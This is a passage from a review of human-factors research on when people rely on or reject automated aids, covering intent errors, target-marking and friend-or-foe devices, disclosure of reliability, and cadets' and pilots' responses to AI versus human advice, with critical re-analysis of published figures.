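The two errors are hard to tell apart from behaviour. Most Fort Sill students who had learned that the detector was far better still chose to rely on themselves, but some of them may not have made intent errors. A student can hear the figures and not believe them, or put her own mistakes down to a slow start. To establish an intent error, an experimenter has to ask which option the person expects to do better and compare the answer with the choice.

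One motive for an intent error is rivalry with the machine. Beck, McKinney, Dzindolet and Pierce (2009) called this the John Henry effect, after the steel driver of American folklore who raced a steam drill, won and died of the effort. They predicted that people with a greater personal investment in performing well without automation would be less willing to use it. In their experiments, participants learned how many errors they and a machine had made at detecting targets, and the results supported the prediction. Feedback showing that the machine makes fewer errors might therefore even backfire, by making a proud operator try to beat it.

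Having done a task by hand doesn't seem to be enough to create such a rivalry. In Patton's first experiment, people who began with the manual version later switched the automation on more often than people who began with the automated one. Perhaps they had learned what the automation saved them. But this automation only flashed a warning when a simulated truck was full and left the dispatching to the participants, who could accept such a reminder without feeling that a machine had beaten them.

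In the thesis *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, Cornelius (2015) looked for intent errors in simulated firing decisions like those soldiers make in combat. The title refers to fast, intuitive thinking (S1) and slow, deliberate thinking (S2). Some participants worked without help, and others could rely on advice from a machine that never made an error. Correct decisions earned zero, three or six credit points, depending on the group.

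Participants with the machine made fewer errors than those without it. They also responded faster when they chose correctly whether to rely on it, and slower when they chose wrongly. Cornelius had expected wrong choices to take longer, reasoning that people follow a perfect machine by intuition and have to think to go against it. If so, some people reject the machine after thinking about it, and telling them to think harder would not help. But a difficult image could also make a person slow and wrong, so the timing alone doesn't show that anyone knowingly chose the worse option.

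The number of credit points made no significant difference, which does not support the prediction by Dzindolet and colleagues that larger rewards would reduce disuse. But six credit points matter far less than the consequences of a real decision to fire.

### Workload and difficulty

Older studies found little sign that people hand over more when a task gets harder, although one would expect that too. Patton ran three experiments to find out why. In all three, the automation gave information or a recommendation but never acted, so participants were choosing whether to have an adviser.

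In the first experiment, about 150 undergraduates dispatched trucks as they filled up while also matching package barcodes. The automation helped only with the trucks and was right 86% of the time. Patton made the barcodes harder to tell apart, which reduced accuracy from 93% to 81% on the barcodes and from 63% to 57% on the trucks. Participants noticed the extra workload, but they were about as confident as before that they could handle the trucks by hand, and they didn't switch the automation on more often.

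The second experiment made the automated task itself harder. Fifty people steered a ship on a screen and tried to identify which of 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships was hunting or shadowing them. An aid highlighted suspicious ships. Participants identified the hostile ship and its behaviour in 43% of trials with the aid and 26% without it. When they could choose whether to use the aid, they switched it on in 52% of trials with 5 ships and 63% of trials with 20. That difference was statistically significant, but the test across all four difficulty levels was not, so difficulty had at most a small effect on how often people used the aid.

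More surprisingly, the people who did worst on their own were no more likely to use the aid (the correlation was .007). People whose scores it had improved more didn't clearly use it more, either. After every trial they learned only whether their final answer was right, not whether a mistake was theirs or the aid's, and someone tracking twenty ships may well not be able to work that out.

For the third experiment, Patton analysed 86 people and widened the range of difficulty.

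| Number of ships | Accuracy | Perceived difficulty (1 to 5) | Share of trials with aid switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 2.37 | 45% |
| 15 | 56% | 4.06 | 78% |
| 28 | 49% | 4.29 | 83% |

Use of the aid and perceived difficulty both rose steeply between 2 and 15 ships and hardly at all after that. The experiment doesn't establish Patton's conclusion that people respond to how hard a task seems, though it may be true. Patton tried to make 15 ships seem harder to one group than to another by showing the groups either 2 or 28 ships first, but both rated the difficulty about the same. In a statistical model that included all the measures, self-confidence and the number of ships predicted use of the aid, but perceived difficulty did not.

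Self-confidence is therefore the more promising explanation. It fell sharply between 2 and 15 ships and then levelled off, much as use of the aid rose and levelled off. It was also only loosely correlated (.34) with how well people did by hand. If people decide by how capable they feel, making a task harder will lead them to hand it over only if they notice they are doing worse, which the truck dispatchers apparently didn't.

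Even so, trust minus self-confidence explained only about 10% of the variance in use, far less than Lee's model did, though the figures are not really comparable because Lee followed the same operators over time and allowed for their individual biases. A commander who knows how much a soldier trusts a machine and how confident the soldier is in herself is still unlikely to predict very accurately whether she will switch it on.

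### Deciding to use a machine and deciding to watch it

Operators who hand over a task often must also decide how closely to monitor the machine. Someone may wrongly refuse to use a good machine, or use it and wrongly fail to check it. Drzakowski studied both decisions in a simulation of airport security. The 253 undergraduates who took part had 20 minutes to search as many X-ray images of luggage as they could for guns and knives, which were present in 30% of the bags. They lost points for every minute that passed, and the best scorer in each group won $50. They could choose to use an automatic weapons detector, and those who did could overrule it.

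Before the task, Drzakowski gave participants false feedback on a one-minute practice run to raise or lower their self-confidence. They also watched a demonstration in which the detector either worked properly or made mistakes and broke down. Participants who trusted and liked the detector more used it more. Self-confidence had no significant effect, alone or in combination with trust. This goes against Lee and Moray's account, though a minute of practice may not have given participants a firm view of their own ability.

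In Drzakowski's study, trust and liking were also associated with more monitoring, the opposite of what most researchers would expect. Lee found that operators checked untrusted controllers more often. Patton's review of eye-tracking studies likewise found that people with more trust monitored less, with an average correlation of −.31, but that average comes from two small studies. Drzakowski's result may have come from the measurement method. The analysis counted participants' disagreements with the detector, and a person who seldom uses a detector has few opportunities to disagree with it.

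How often operators use a machine doesn't show how well they monitor it, or would monitor it if they used it. An operator can be too reluctant to hand over a task and then, once she has handed it over, monitor the machine too little. The allocation version at Fort Sill could not have detected poor monitoring, because students who chose the detector had nothing left to monitor.

### When keeping a task is reasonable

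In all these experiments, keeping a task counts as a mistake if the machine would have scored higher. But a person may care about things other than the score, and some of these are good reasons to keep the task.

The clearest reason for operators to keep a task is to stay skilled at it. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who regard the operator as unreliable still expect the operator to take over in abnormal conditions. A pilot who never flies by hand may not be ready to do so. In a survey by the Flight Safety Foundation (2010), 33% of 105 responses described the loss of traditional flying skills as a significant issue in daily flying. One pilot reported relying increasingly on the automation as hand-flying hours fell. These are pilots' opinions, not measurements of their skill, but the concern is sensible.

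Manual practice lowers accuracy while the machine is available but raises it when the operator has to take over, so how much practice is justified can be calculated. In an invented example, the machine does a task correctly 95% of the time. The operator manages 90% if she is in practice and 70% if she is not. She stays in practice by doing one task in ten herself, and she also has to do the task whenever the machine is unavailable.

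| Machine unavailable | Always hands over | Keeps one task in ten for practice | Keeps every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 94.8% | 94.5% | 90% |
| 5% of the time | 93.8% | 94.3% | 90% |
| 10% of the time | 92.5% | 94.1% | 90% |

Practice is worthwhile once the machine is unavailable more than about 2.4% of the time. Keeping every task is never the best policy here, because the operator can maintain her skill with much less loss by doing only some tasks by hand. These should preferably be tasks where an error would do little harm. Maintaining skill doesn't justify the choice of the student who relied on her own past decisions instead of the detector's to earn a cafeteria coupon, since she had no later task to practise for.

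Responsibility is a more difficult case. Drzakowski observes that people blame the operator for an accident, not the machine. A person who must answer for a decision may reasonably want to make it herself, particularly if she couldn't explain the machine's decision. Some Fort Sill students simply thought it fair to be paid for their own work. But being responsible for a result is also a reason to choose whatever is most likely to make it a good one. Other people may die if a gunner prefers her own judgement, whereas a student bears the consequences herself.

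An operator who wants control and expects to do as well as the machine loses nothing by keeping the task, and it would be odd to call that an error. If the machine is better, an experimenter could measure how much accuracy she would give up to stay in charge by increasing the penalty for keeping the task in steps and recording when people give it up. Muir and Moray did part of this by imposing a small penalty for manual control, though their purpose was to get people to use the automation.

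Many participants gave up some accuracy or reward to keep a task, and in a few cases they said why. But none of the experiments measured how much people valued skill, responsibility or control, so they can't show whether keeping the task was reasonable by the participants' own standards. The juice-plant operators who carried on by hand until the process failed are harder to defend, because staying in control was of little use to them once they could no longer control the plant.

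## Target-marking aids for soldiers

Some of an aid's answers deserve more trust than others, so an operator who has switched it on still has to decide how much to trust each one. The Fort Sill students heard one accuracy figure for their contrast detector, covering both "present" and "absent" answers. In contrast, the US Army's combat identification devices, which tell friend from foe, give one answer that is almost always right and another that may mean very little.

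Armies want target-marking aids because soldiers sometimes shoot at their own side. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) cites estimates of 10% to 15% for the rate of friendly fire in the two world wars, and a figure of nearly 80% for British casualties in the 1991 Gulf War.

To check a figure in the distance, a soldier aims a rifle-mounted interrogator, which sends out a coded signal. If the figure is a friendly soldier with a transponder, the transponder replies. When the equipment works, a reply identifies the figure as a friend with over 99% confidence. If no reply comes, the figure is "unknown" and could be an enemy, a civilian, an ally without a transponder or a friend whose transponder has failed.

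### What silence means

How often an "unknown" is an enemy depends on who else is in the area. In an invented example, a patrol is equally likely to aim at any of 70 people, of whom 20 are enemies and 50 are friendly soldiers with transponders. One transponder has failed, so the device gets no reply from 21 people, and 20 of them are enemies. If friendly troops without transponders then arrive, a smaller share of the unknowns are enemies.

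| Friendly troops without transponders | People who give no reply | Chance that an "unknown" is an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 95% |
| 10 | 31 | 65% |
| 20 | 41 | 49% |
| 60 | 81 | 25% |

In general, the chance is

*E* ÷ (*E* + *M* + *N*),

where *E* is the number of enemies, *M* the number of friends whose transponders fail and *N* the number of other people without transponders.

The equipment works equally well in every row, and a reply still means "friend". But a soldier who has learned from experience that silence means an enemy will be wrong 35% of the time if 10 troops without transponders have arrived, and 75% of the time if 60 have. The device can't warn her of this. To calibrate her trust in an "unknown", she needs to know who is nearby, and she may have to get that information from headquarters.

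Bryant and Smith tested two aids in a simulation in which 24 people played an infantry soldier and tried to shoot only enemies. One was a rifle-mounted device that showed a blue light for a friend and stayed dark for anyone else. The other was a blue-force tracker, a hand-held display of where friendly soldiers are. Participants shot more of the enemies and fewer friendly soldiers with either aid than without one, and neither aid was better overall.

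However, participants leaned towards shooting when they had the tracker and towards holding fire when they had the rifle device. Perhaps a figure missing from a map that seems to show every friend looks more like an enemy than a figure who doesn't light the rifle device's lamp. If so, people can interpret the lack of a friend signal differently depending on the aid, even when the aids give similar information.

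### False alarms and misses

Other aids mark possible targets on a screen or in a soldier's field of view. Their designers choose how much an object must resemble a target before the software marks it. Lowering this threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms. Designers usually prefer a low threshold because a missed mine or tank can kill people.

False alarms and misses should affect behaviour differently. After false alarms, people learn to doubt the aid's marks and may start to ignore even correct ones, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. After misses, they keep searching for themselves because they no longer trust that an unmarked scene is free of targets.

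An overall reliability figure does not show this difference. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, used a simulated mine detector with two settings, both right on 83% of sonar images. Half of the images contained a mine. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the numbers of errors.

| Setting | Mines marked | False alarms | Chance that a mark is right | Chance that silence is right |
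|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | 39 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 87% | 80% |
| Many false alarms | 45 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 79% | 88% |

Real targets are much rarer. If only one image in 100 contained a mine, 6% of marked images would contain one on the first setting and 4% on the second, while more than 99.7% of unmarked images would contain none on either setting. An operator could then quite reasonably doubt a mark, but would still have to check it if a missed mine could sink a ship.

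Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues directly compared misses with false alarms in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (2018). They asked 140 civilians to click on every tank in grassland scenes where tank icons floated over some of the objects. The aid's only errors were misses for one group, leaving some tanks without icons, and false alarms for the other, putting icons over some houses. Its reliability varied from 25% to 100%.

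The aid's misses never made people less accurate than they were without it. People searched for longer and found the unmarked tanks themselves, though they reported more mental fatigue. False alarms did much more harm. Even a fairly small number made people overlook more tanks than they did without the aid, especially distant ones. People also spent less time searching as false alarms became more common.

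Monfort and colleagues found that people accepted more false marks as the aid got worse. The "cry wolf" effect would explain why people also overlooked tanks that had an icon, but it predicts that they would accept fewer false marks. The researchers suggest that participants were overwhelmed and gave up.

A simpler explanation for the accepted marks is that wrongly marked houses replaced tanks as reliability fell. The false-alarm group saw 30 tanks and 6 marked houses at 85% reliability, but 9 tanks and 27 marked houses at 25%. The researchers measured the share of a participant's clicks that landed on something other than a tank. For someone who always clicked on 90% of tanks and 10% of marked houses, that share would rise from about 2% at 85% reliability to 25% at 25% reliability, without the person becoming more gullible.

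Having fewer tanks to find may also have contributed to the shorter searches and missed targets, since people tend to stop searching early when targets are rare. The group whose aid missed targets always had 36 tanks to find, so the comparison between the groups probably exaggerates the harm of false alarms.

*Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) still gives a good reason not to set one minimum reliability for all aids. Earlier reviews had suggested that automation helps people if it is right more than about 70% of the time. Monfort found that this threshold depends on the type of error, the distance of the target, and whether people have to find a vehicle or identify it.

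### Tests with military personnel

Soldiers sometimes benefit from aids that mark targets imperfectly. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017), 28 soldiers detected and identified simulated people in an immersive virtual environment. They detected more people with the aid than without it, and the benefit was greatest at night. They also told hostile figures from friendly ones more accurately when the aid had marked the figure.

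In some conditions, the aid was more likely to mark hostile figures than friendly ones, or the reverse, so a mark was also evidence of whether a figure was hostile or friendly. The soldiers used this evidence, but less than they should have. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", where beta is a measure of how much evidence a person wants before giving a particular answer. Similarly, people at Fort Sill gave an aid some weight but adjusted too little to how good it was.

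A newer study of specialists, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), found no such benefit. Its analysis included 36 active-duty personnel formally trained to find threats on the sea floor. The participants scrolled through sonar scans in which software had circled possible targets, and accepted or rejected each circle. The software imitated the secret error rates of systems now in service.

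When rested, the operators found 79.4% of the main targets with the aid and 78.7% without it, and the aid did not help them avoid false alarms. They accepted about 27% of its wrong marks and rejected about 22% of its correct ones. Smith and colleagues count the first as misuse and the second as disuse, and consider both rates fairly low.

But these rates alone aren't enough to determine how much the marks influenced the operators. The operators accepted 78% of correct marks, which is almost exactly the share of targets they found without help. They may have inspected each circled object and judged it as they would have without the circle. To show that the marks misled the operators, the researchers would need to know how often operators mistook the same objects for targets when they weren't circled.

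The contrast with Reiner and colleagues could arise partly because the navy operators had practised their task and had up to three hours to search, while a soldier looking for people at night may easily overlook someone whom a mark would reveal. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports a small live-fire test that also suggests visibility matters. Twelve military police soldiers fired rifles fitted with an identification system while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light, and the goggles had a significant effect.

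The next aids may help most with the search for targets. Soldiers now watch the video from their small drones by eye for long periods. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) describes work on software that picks out possible threats in that video. A squad on the move has less time to examine each mark than the navy operators had, so results from one setting may not apply to the other.

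### When behaviour changes and stated trust does not

In the tank experiment, participants whose aid gave false alarms were more than four times as likely to overlook a tank as those whose aid missed tanks, yet both groups reported trusting their aids about equally. Monfort and colleagues conclude that soldiers may not notice how an aid is affecting them. If soldiers could adjust the threshold themselves, they might therefore make the aid so sensitive that they found fewer targets.

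Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found a similar gap in a simpler task. They analysed data from 80 online participants, who judged whether an image was mostly blue or mostly orange, saw an aid's answer and could then change their own. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Participants switched to the aid's answer more often as the aid improved and less often as it got worse, but neither group's stated trust changed noticeably.

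They could have done this without learning anything about the aid. When a reliable aid disagrees with someone, she is probably wrong and may well have been unsure to begin with. She is more often right and confident when an unreliable aid disagrees with her, so she keeps her answer. Her behaviour will then vary with the aid's reliability even if her opinion of the aid stays the same.

The navy study found the reverse. Over about 24 hours without sleep, operators' average stated trust in the software fell from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale, but their rates of accepting wrong marks and rejecting right ones did not clearly change. The software didn't get worse, so either tiredness or repeated use must have lowered their trust. The study can't separate the two because every operator used the software repeatedly as the night went on.

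Tired operators also became more confident in their false alarms. In real operations, commanders use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object, so the harm could come after detection, when they act on the ratings.

It is also uncertain whether trust questionnaires measure the right thing in soldiers. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Army programme that collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top exercise to live firing. The researchers wrote a new questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether soldiers would prefer an AI weapon or a "battle buddy" for tasks such as providing covering fire. The answers did not group together as answers about trust should, and the researchers concluded that this version may not measure trust clearly. Until there is a better questionnaire,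 how soldiers respond to a mark is safer evidence of their trust than their answers.

### Telling users how reliable an aid is

An obvious remedy for poor calibration is to tell people how often the aid is wrong. Knocton and colleagues tried this with 70 people from a university community, who looked for mines using the detector on both of its settings. Before each set of images, half learned whether to expect false alarms on 12% or 24% of the images without a mine. The others heard only that the detector was imperfect and that its false alarm rate could change.

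The informed group trusted the detector more, but neither group trusted it differently on the two settings. The information also affected people's answers. Uninformed people reported mines more readily when the detector gave more false alarms, while informed people answered about the same way on both settings, possibly because they discounted some of the extra marks.

Knowing the detector's false alarm rate didn't make participants any better at telling mines from other objects. The detector itself gave them little help. They were right on 81% and 82% of images with it, compared with 84% in their second session without it and 70% in their first, when they were still learning. Since the detector didn't improve their results, trusting it more was not better calibration.

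Disclosure failed more seriously in Bryant and Smith's second experiment, again with 24 people, which delayed the tracker's display by ten seconds. Participants shot at friends significantly more often, whether or not they knew about the delay. A warning might not help because someone walking at 5 km/h covers about 14 metres in ten seconds, and a soldier who knows that the map is out of date still doesn't know where her friends have gone. She could only hold her fire more often, but participants showed a strong tendency to shoot.

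So disclosure seems most likely to help if it changes what a person should do about a particular answer. A soldier who hears "This device is 83% reliable" still doesn't know whether to doubt a mark or its absence. But if she hears "Allied troops without transponders are entering your sector", she knows not to treat the lack of a response as a sign of an enemy. Reiner and colleagues similarly suggest telling soldiers if an aid is known to favour hostile or friendly targets, which might help them adjust further than they did unprompted.

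A general reliability figure also goes out of date when conditions change. Current target classifiers do badly in complex environments that their training data don't cover, according to *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* (2024). The paper deals with ways to show soldiers the uncertainty of each threat assessment in augmented reality, which could help them decide which marks to check first. But Bartlett and McCarley's participants did no better when their aid showed the strength of its evidence, and a classifier's uncertainty estimates may also be wrong in unfamiliar terrain.

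Commanders may have no error rate to disclose for a new system and can only say how thoroughly its makers have tested it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the experimenters gave West Point cadets this information about testing.

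## Cadets and pilots weighing advice from people and algorithms

The cadets had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and then received advice they believed came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser was described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or still going through both. The descriptions of the algorithm and the analyst differed only in the word for the adviser. The experiment could therefore show whether future officers respond to who is advising them, to how well tested the adviser is, or to both.

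### The nine-country experiment

The design comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which used it with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. Participants learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. The adviser then gave its own identification, and participants could change their answer. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

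Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so more often when the adviser was well tested, but by less than two percentage points.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how people's knowledge of AI affects their response to it. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. People at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people in the middle and 16% for people at the top. The researchers conclude that beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little overrate it, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

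The curve shows how readily people took AI advice, but not how often the advice misled them, because someone who changes an answer may be correcting a mistake. A smaller result does address whether people switched at the right times. Among those who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose with knowledge of AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

People who were better at the task also changed their answers less often. Those who got every practice aircraft right did so after 18% of the AI's advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. This fits Lee and Moray's account of trust and self-confidence. But skill made no difference with the well-tested human analyst, and people changed their answer after about 24% of his advice.

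### The cadets' results

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin report repeating the experiment at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

To see how often AI misled people, the researchers used the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice, which the researchers call automation bias, in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice, which the researchers call algorithm aversion, at nearly the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

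Over all ten rounds, cadets changed their answer almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Among the comparable members of the public, neither the adviser's testing nor its being an AI or a human had a significant effect.

The researchers conclude that cadets are better calibrated than the public and less easily misled, but just as reluctant to take good advice. The first two claims hold up fairly well, but the third depends on what counts as rejecting advice.

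### What the percentages measure

The 44.4% rate is a share of 516 trials, so it does not mean that the cadets rejected nearly half of the good advice they received. Each of the 236 cadets judged five easier aircraft, and the adviser was an AI about 44% of the time, which makes about 519 trials. The 516 must therefore be more or less all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was wrong or agreed with the cadet's first answer. The public's 1,592 trials fit the same reading.

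The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right, so it was right in about half of these trials. The last row of the table uses that proportion. The adjusted rates in the fourth row come from the paper's statistical model, which allows for differences in age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and attitudes to AI.

| Easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
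| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to the AI's right answer | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| As a share of trials with right advice, estimated | 89% | 90% |

The adjusted rates for following wrong advice are about twice the simple rates, mainly because they exclude trials with right advice, where nobody could make this mistake. The adjustment itself changes little. Without it, the rates on trials with wrong advice are 7.8% (20 of about 258) and 18.0% (143 of about 796).

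More seriously, the figures for algorithm aversion seem to count a cadet as rejecting correct advice if she kept a correct first answer, even though the AI agreed with her. A cadet who identified every aircraft correctly and ignored all bad advice would then score 0% for automation bias and 50% for algorithm aversion. The paper's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups is therefore of little use.

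A better measure would cover only the trials on which the AI was right and the participant's first answer was wrong. The paper doesn't give this figure, but it is possible to estimate it. Let *a* be the share of first answers that were right, and *k* the share of trials with right advice on which people did not switch. If nobody abandons a right answer when the AI agrees with it, people reject correct advice in

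(*k* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

of the cases in which they need it. The table gives *k* as about .89 for cadets and .90 for the public. The value of *a* in these rounds is unknown, but in practice cadets got 77% right and the public 52%. With those values, cadets rejected about half of the correct advice they needed and the public about 80%.

The same approach works for wrong advice, which can mislead only people whose first answer was right. In those cases, cadets gave up their right answer about 10% of the time, and members of the public about 35% of the time.

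These are rough estimates, because practice was easier and had no time limit. The public probably did better in the easier rounds than the 52% suggests, since otherwise they would have been more willing to give up right answers than wrong ones. If they got 65% right, they switched in about 28% of disagreements regardless of who was right. But as long as the cadets' first answers were more accurate than the public's, the cadets rejected less of the correct advice they needed. The cadets had better resolution, in Lee and See's terms, because they switched mostly when they were wrong. This supports the claim that the cadets used advice better than the public, and contradicts the finding that the two groups were equally averse to it.

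The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often people switched. In its summary tables, cadets switched in 14% of trials with advice and the public in 23%. In the text, the rates are 6.5% for cadets with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, and 12.1% and 11.1% for the public. For each group, the two rates in the text add up to roughly the rate in the tables. The rates in the text are probably switches after one kind of advice as a share of all trials with advice of either kind. If so, the true rates are about double, and cadets would have switched after about 17% of the advice from well-tested advisers and 9% of the advice from the others, instead of 8.5% and 4.6%. The comparison between advisers stays the same.

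### Why the cadets did better

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the researchers suggest that this training may explain their results, though they say they can't prove it. Their statistical model doesn't support this explanation, because people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow its wrong advice once the model accounted for the difference between cadets and the public.

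The cadets may simply have been better at identifying aircraft. The public's 52% in practice is barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The adjustment also wouldn't fully correct for members of the public who may have clicked through the online survey without paying much attention.

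The public also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI became much more familiar in between. The researchers argue that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point is true of the task, but the experiment tests how people respond to advice from an "AI", and the nine-country results suggest that their response varies with what they know about AI. The public sample also came from nine countries and was 43% male, while the cadets attended an American academy and were 72% male. A survey of American students in the same month would have been a much better comparison.

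The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to see many beneficial uses for it, but also more likely to consider it dangerous. Among the public, people who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, whereas among cadets those who disagreed led by 7 points. Despite this scepticism, the cadets did not prefer the human analyst.

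The cadets responded to the description of the adviser's testing, which was their only evidence of its quality. This was reasonable, and it fits Lushenko's (2024) finding in *Trust but verify* that American service members' trust in AI depends on its technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and oversight. But the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one, and the experiment can't show whether the cadets would have noticed that the description was unjustified. In a real unit, someone would have to make sure that the label "extensively tested" was justified.

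Half of the advice was wrong, so anyone who could do better than chance would have scored higher by ignoring it than by always following it. The most accurate participants had the least to gain from it. The cadets' general reluctance to switch therefore made sense here, but it might not with an adviser that was right 90% of the time. Answering before they saw any advice, as in the allocation version at Fort Sill, may have added to this reluctance.

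### Aversion when lives are at stake

These experiments used pictures of aircraft, and participants did not have to decide whether to shoot one down. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to a real decision. It reports two experiments that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of an AI system used in military targeting. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendation reduced the aversion.

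An officer who refuses an AI's proposed strike because it would kill many civilians may be objecting to the strike, not to the algorithm. To tell these objections apart, an experiment has to compare the AI's proposal with the same proposal from a person. According to a commenter on Schneier's post who had looked at the paper, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the preference for human analysts shrank when participants saw more of the AI's source data.

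The Israeli personnel's larger aversion at high stakes seems to conflict with the West Point cadets' indifference, but the two groups had different tasks. The cadets were identifying an object, which has a right answer, while the Israeli personnel were also judging whether an attack was acceptable. People may accept a machine's identification of an object but still want a person's judgment on whether to destroy it. The difference could also come from the participants' backgrounds, since the Israeli personnel served in a military that was already using such systems.

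Reducing aversion helps only if the recommendations are good. Explanations may also affect experienced and inexperienced people differently. In a civilian experiment, *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, people who said they knew the task well reported more trust in an intelligent assistant but followed its advice less. Explanations persuaded only people who knew very little about the task, yet the researchers also found that showing explanations to people who knew more led to automation bias.

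The term "algorithm aversion" originally referred to people relying more on human judgement after seeing an algorithm make a mistake, not to a general dislike of machine advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) recounts experiments that showed this effect, including those at Fort Sill. Other experiments found the opposite preference, and in one of them people continued to favour an "expert system" over a human even after it had erred. Military participants who reject an untried system may therefore have different reasons from those who reject a system they have seen fail.

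People don't always resist moral advice from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months in a command-and-control simulation, 41 with a robot assistant that had a human-like face and 21 with a human assistant. The cadets then chose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 48.8% of those with the robot and 47.6% of those with the human changed their answer.

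The groups were small, so the true difference could be 25 percentage points in either direction. Also, no group answered twice without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the assistant gave the opposite advice, and 16 ended up back at their original answer. Perhaps the cadets found the question very hard and were responding to the last consideration they had heard, more than trusting either adviser.

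### Pilots choosing between a controller and an AI

A person who receives advice from one source can fall back on her own judgement, but if two sources contradict each other and she has no time to look for herself, she has to decide which one to believe. In 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course. The cargo crew followed an automatic instruction to descend. The passenger jet's crew received an automatic instruction to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller, and the aircraft collided.

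Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d’automatisation*, put French military aircrew in a similar position. They tested 37 student pilots (average age 24) and 37 operational pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons (average age 38). The scenario was close air support, an air attack on enemies near friendly troops. A human controller on the ground and an autonomous drone with AI each gave participants a satellite image of the target, but the images showed different places. Participants had five seconds to pick one.

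Both images matched the target's description, and the researchers had paired them so that neither looked more likely to be the target. The only useful information was the stated reliability of each source, which was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Every participant saw each of the 16 combinations four times.

| Source with the higher stated reliability | Students who chose the controller | Operational aircrew who chose the controller |
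|---|---|---|
| Controller | 76% | 89% |
| Neither | 60% | 71% |
| AI drone | 37% | 28% |

Both groups usually chose the more reliable source, but they did so more consistently when it was human. When the sources were equally reliable, the operational aircrew clearly preferred the human controller, and the students leaned the same way, though not by enough to rule out chance. Marchand and colleagues had expected older and more experienced people to favour the AI, but found no sign that they did.

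They conclude that the preference for the human is stronger among experienced aircrew, but the gap between 71% and 60% could be due to chance (p = .08). The operational aircrew did follow the stated figures more closely than the students, choosing the more reliable source more often, whether that was the controller or the AI.

Choosing the human when both sources are equally reliable costs nothing, because each is equally likely to be right. The cost arises when the AI is more reliable and people still choose the controller. Suppose that exactly one image shows the target and that the sources make their errors independently. If the controller's reliability is *h* and the machine's is *m*, the chance that the controller is the one who is right is

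*h*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*h*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *h*)].

A modest difference in reliability matters more when the AI and the controller disagree. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the controller 70%, the AI will be right in 79% of their disagreements. If the controller is right only 20% of the time, the AI will be right in 97% of them. On average, across all the pairs in the experiment whose reliability differed, the more reliable source would be right about 85% of the time. At the rates in the table, the operational aircrew would have attacked the right place in about 77% of disagreements when the controller was more reliable, but only 65% when the AI was. For the students, the figures would be 68% and 59%.

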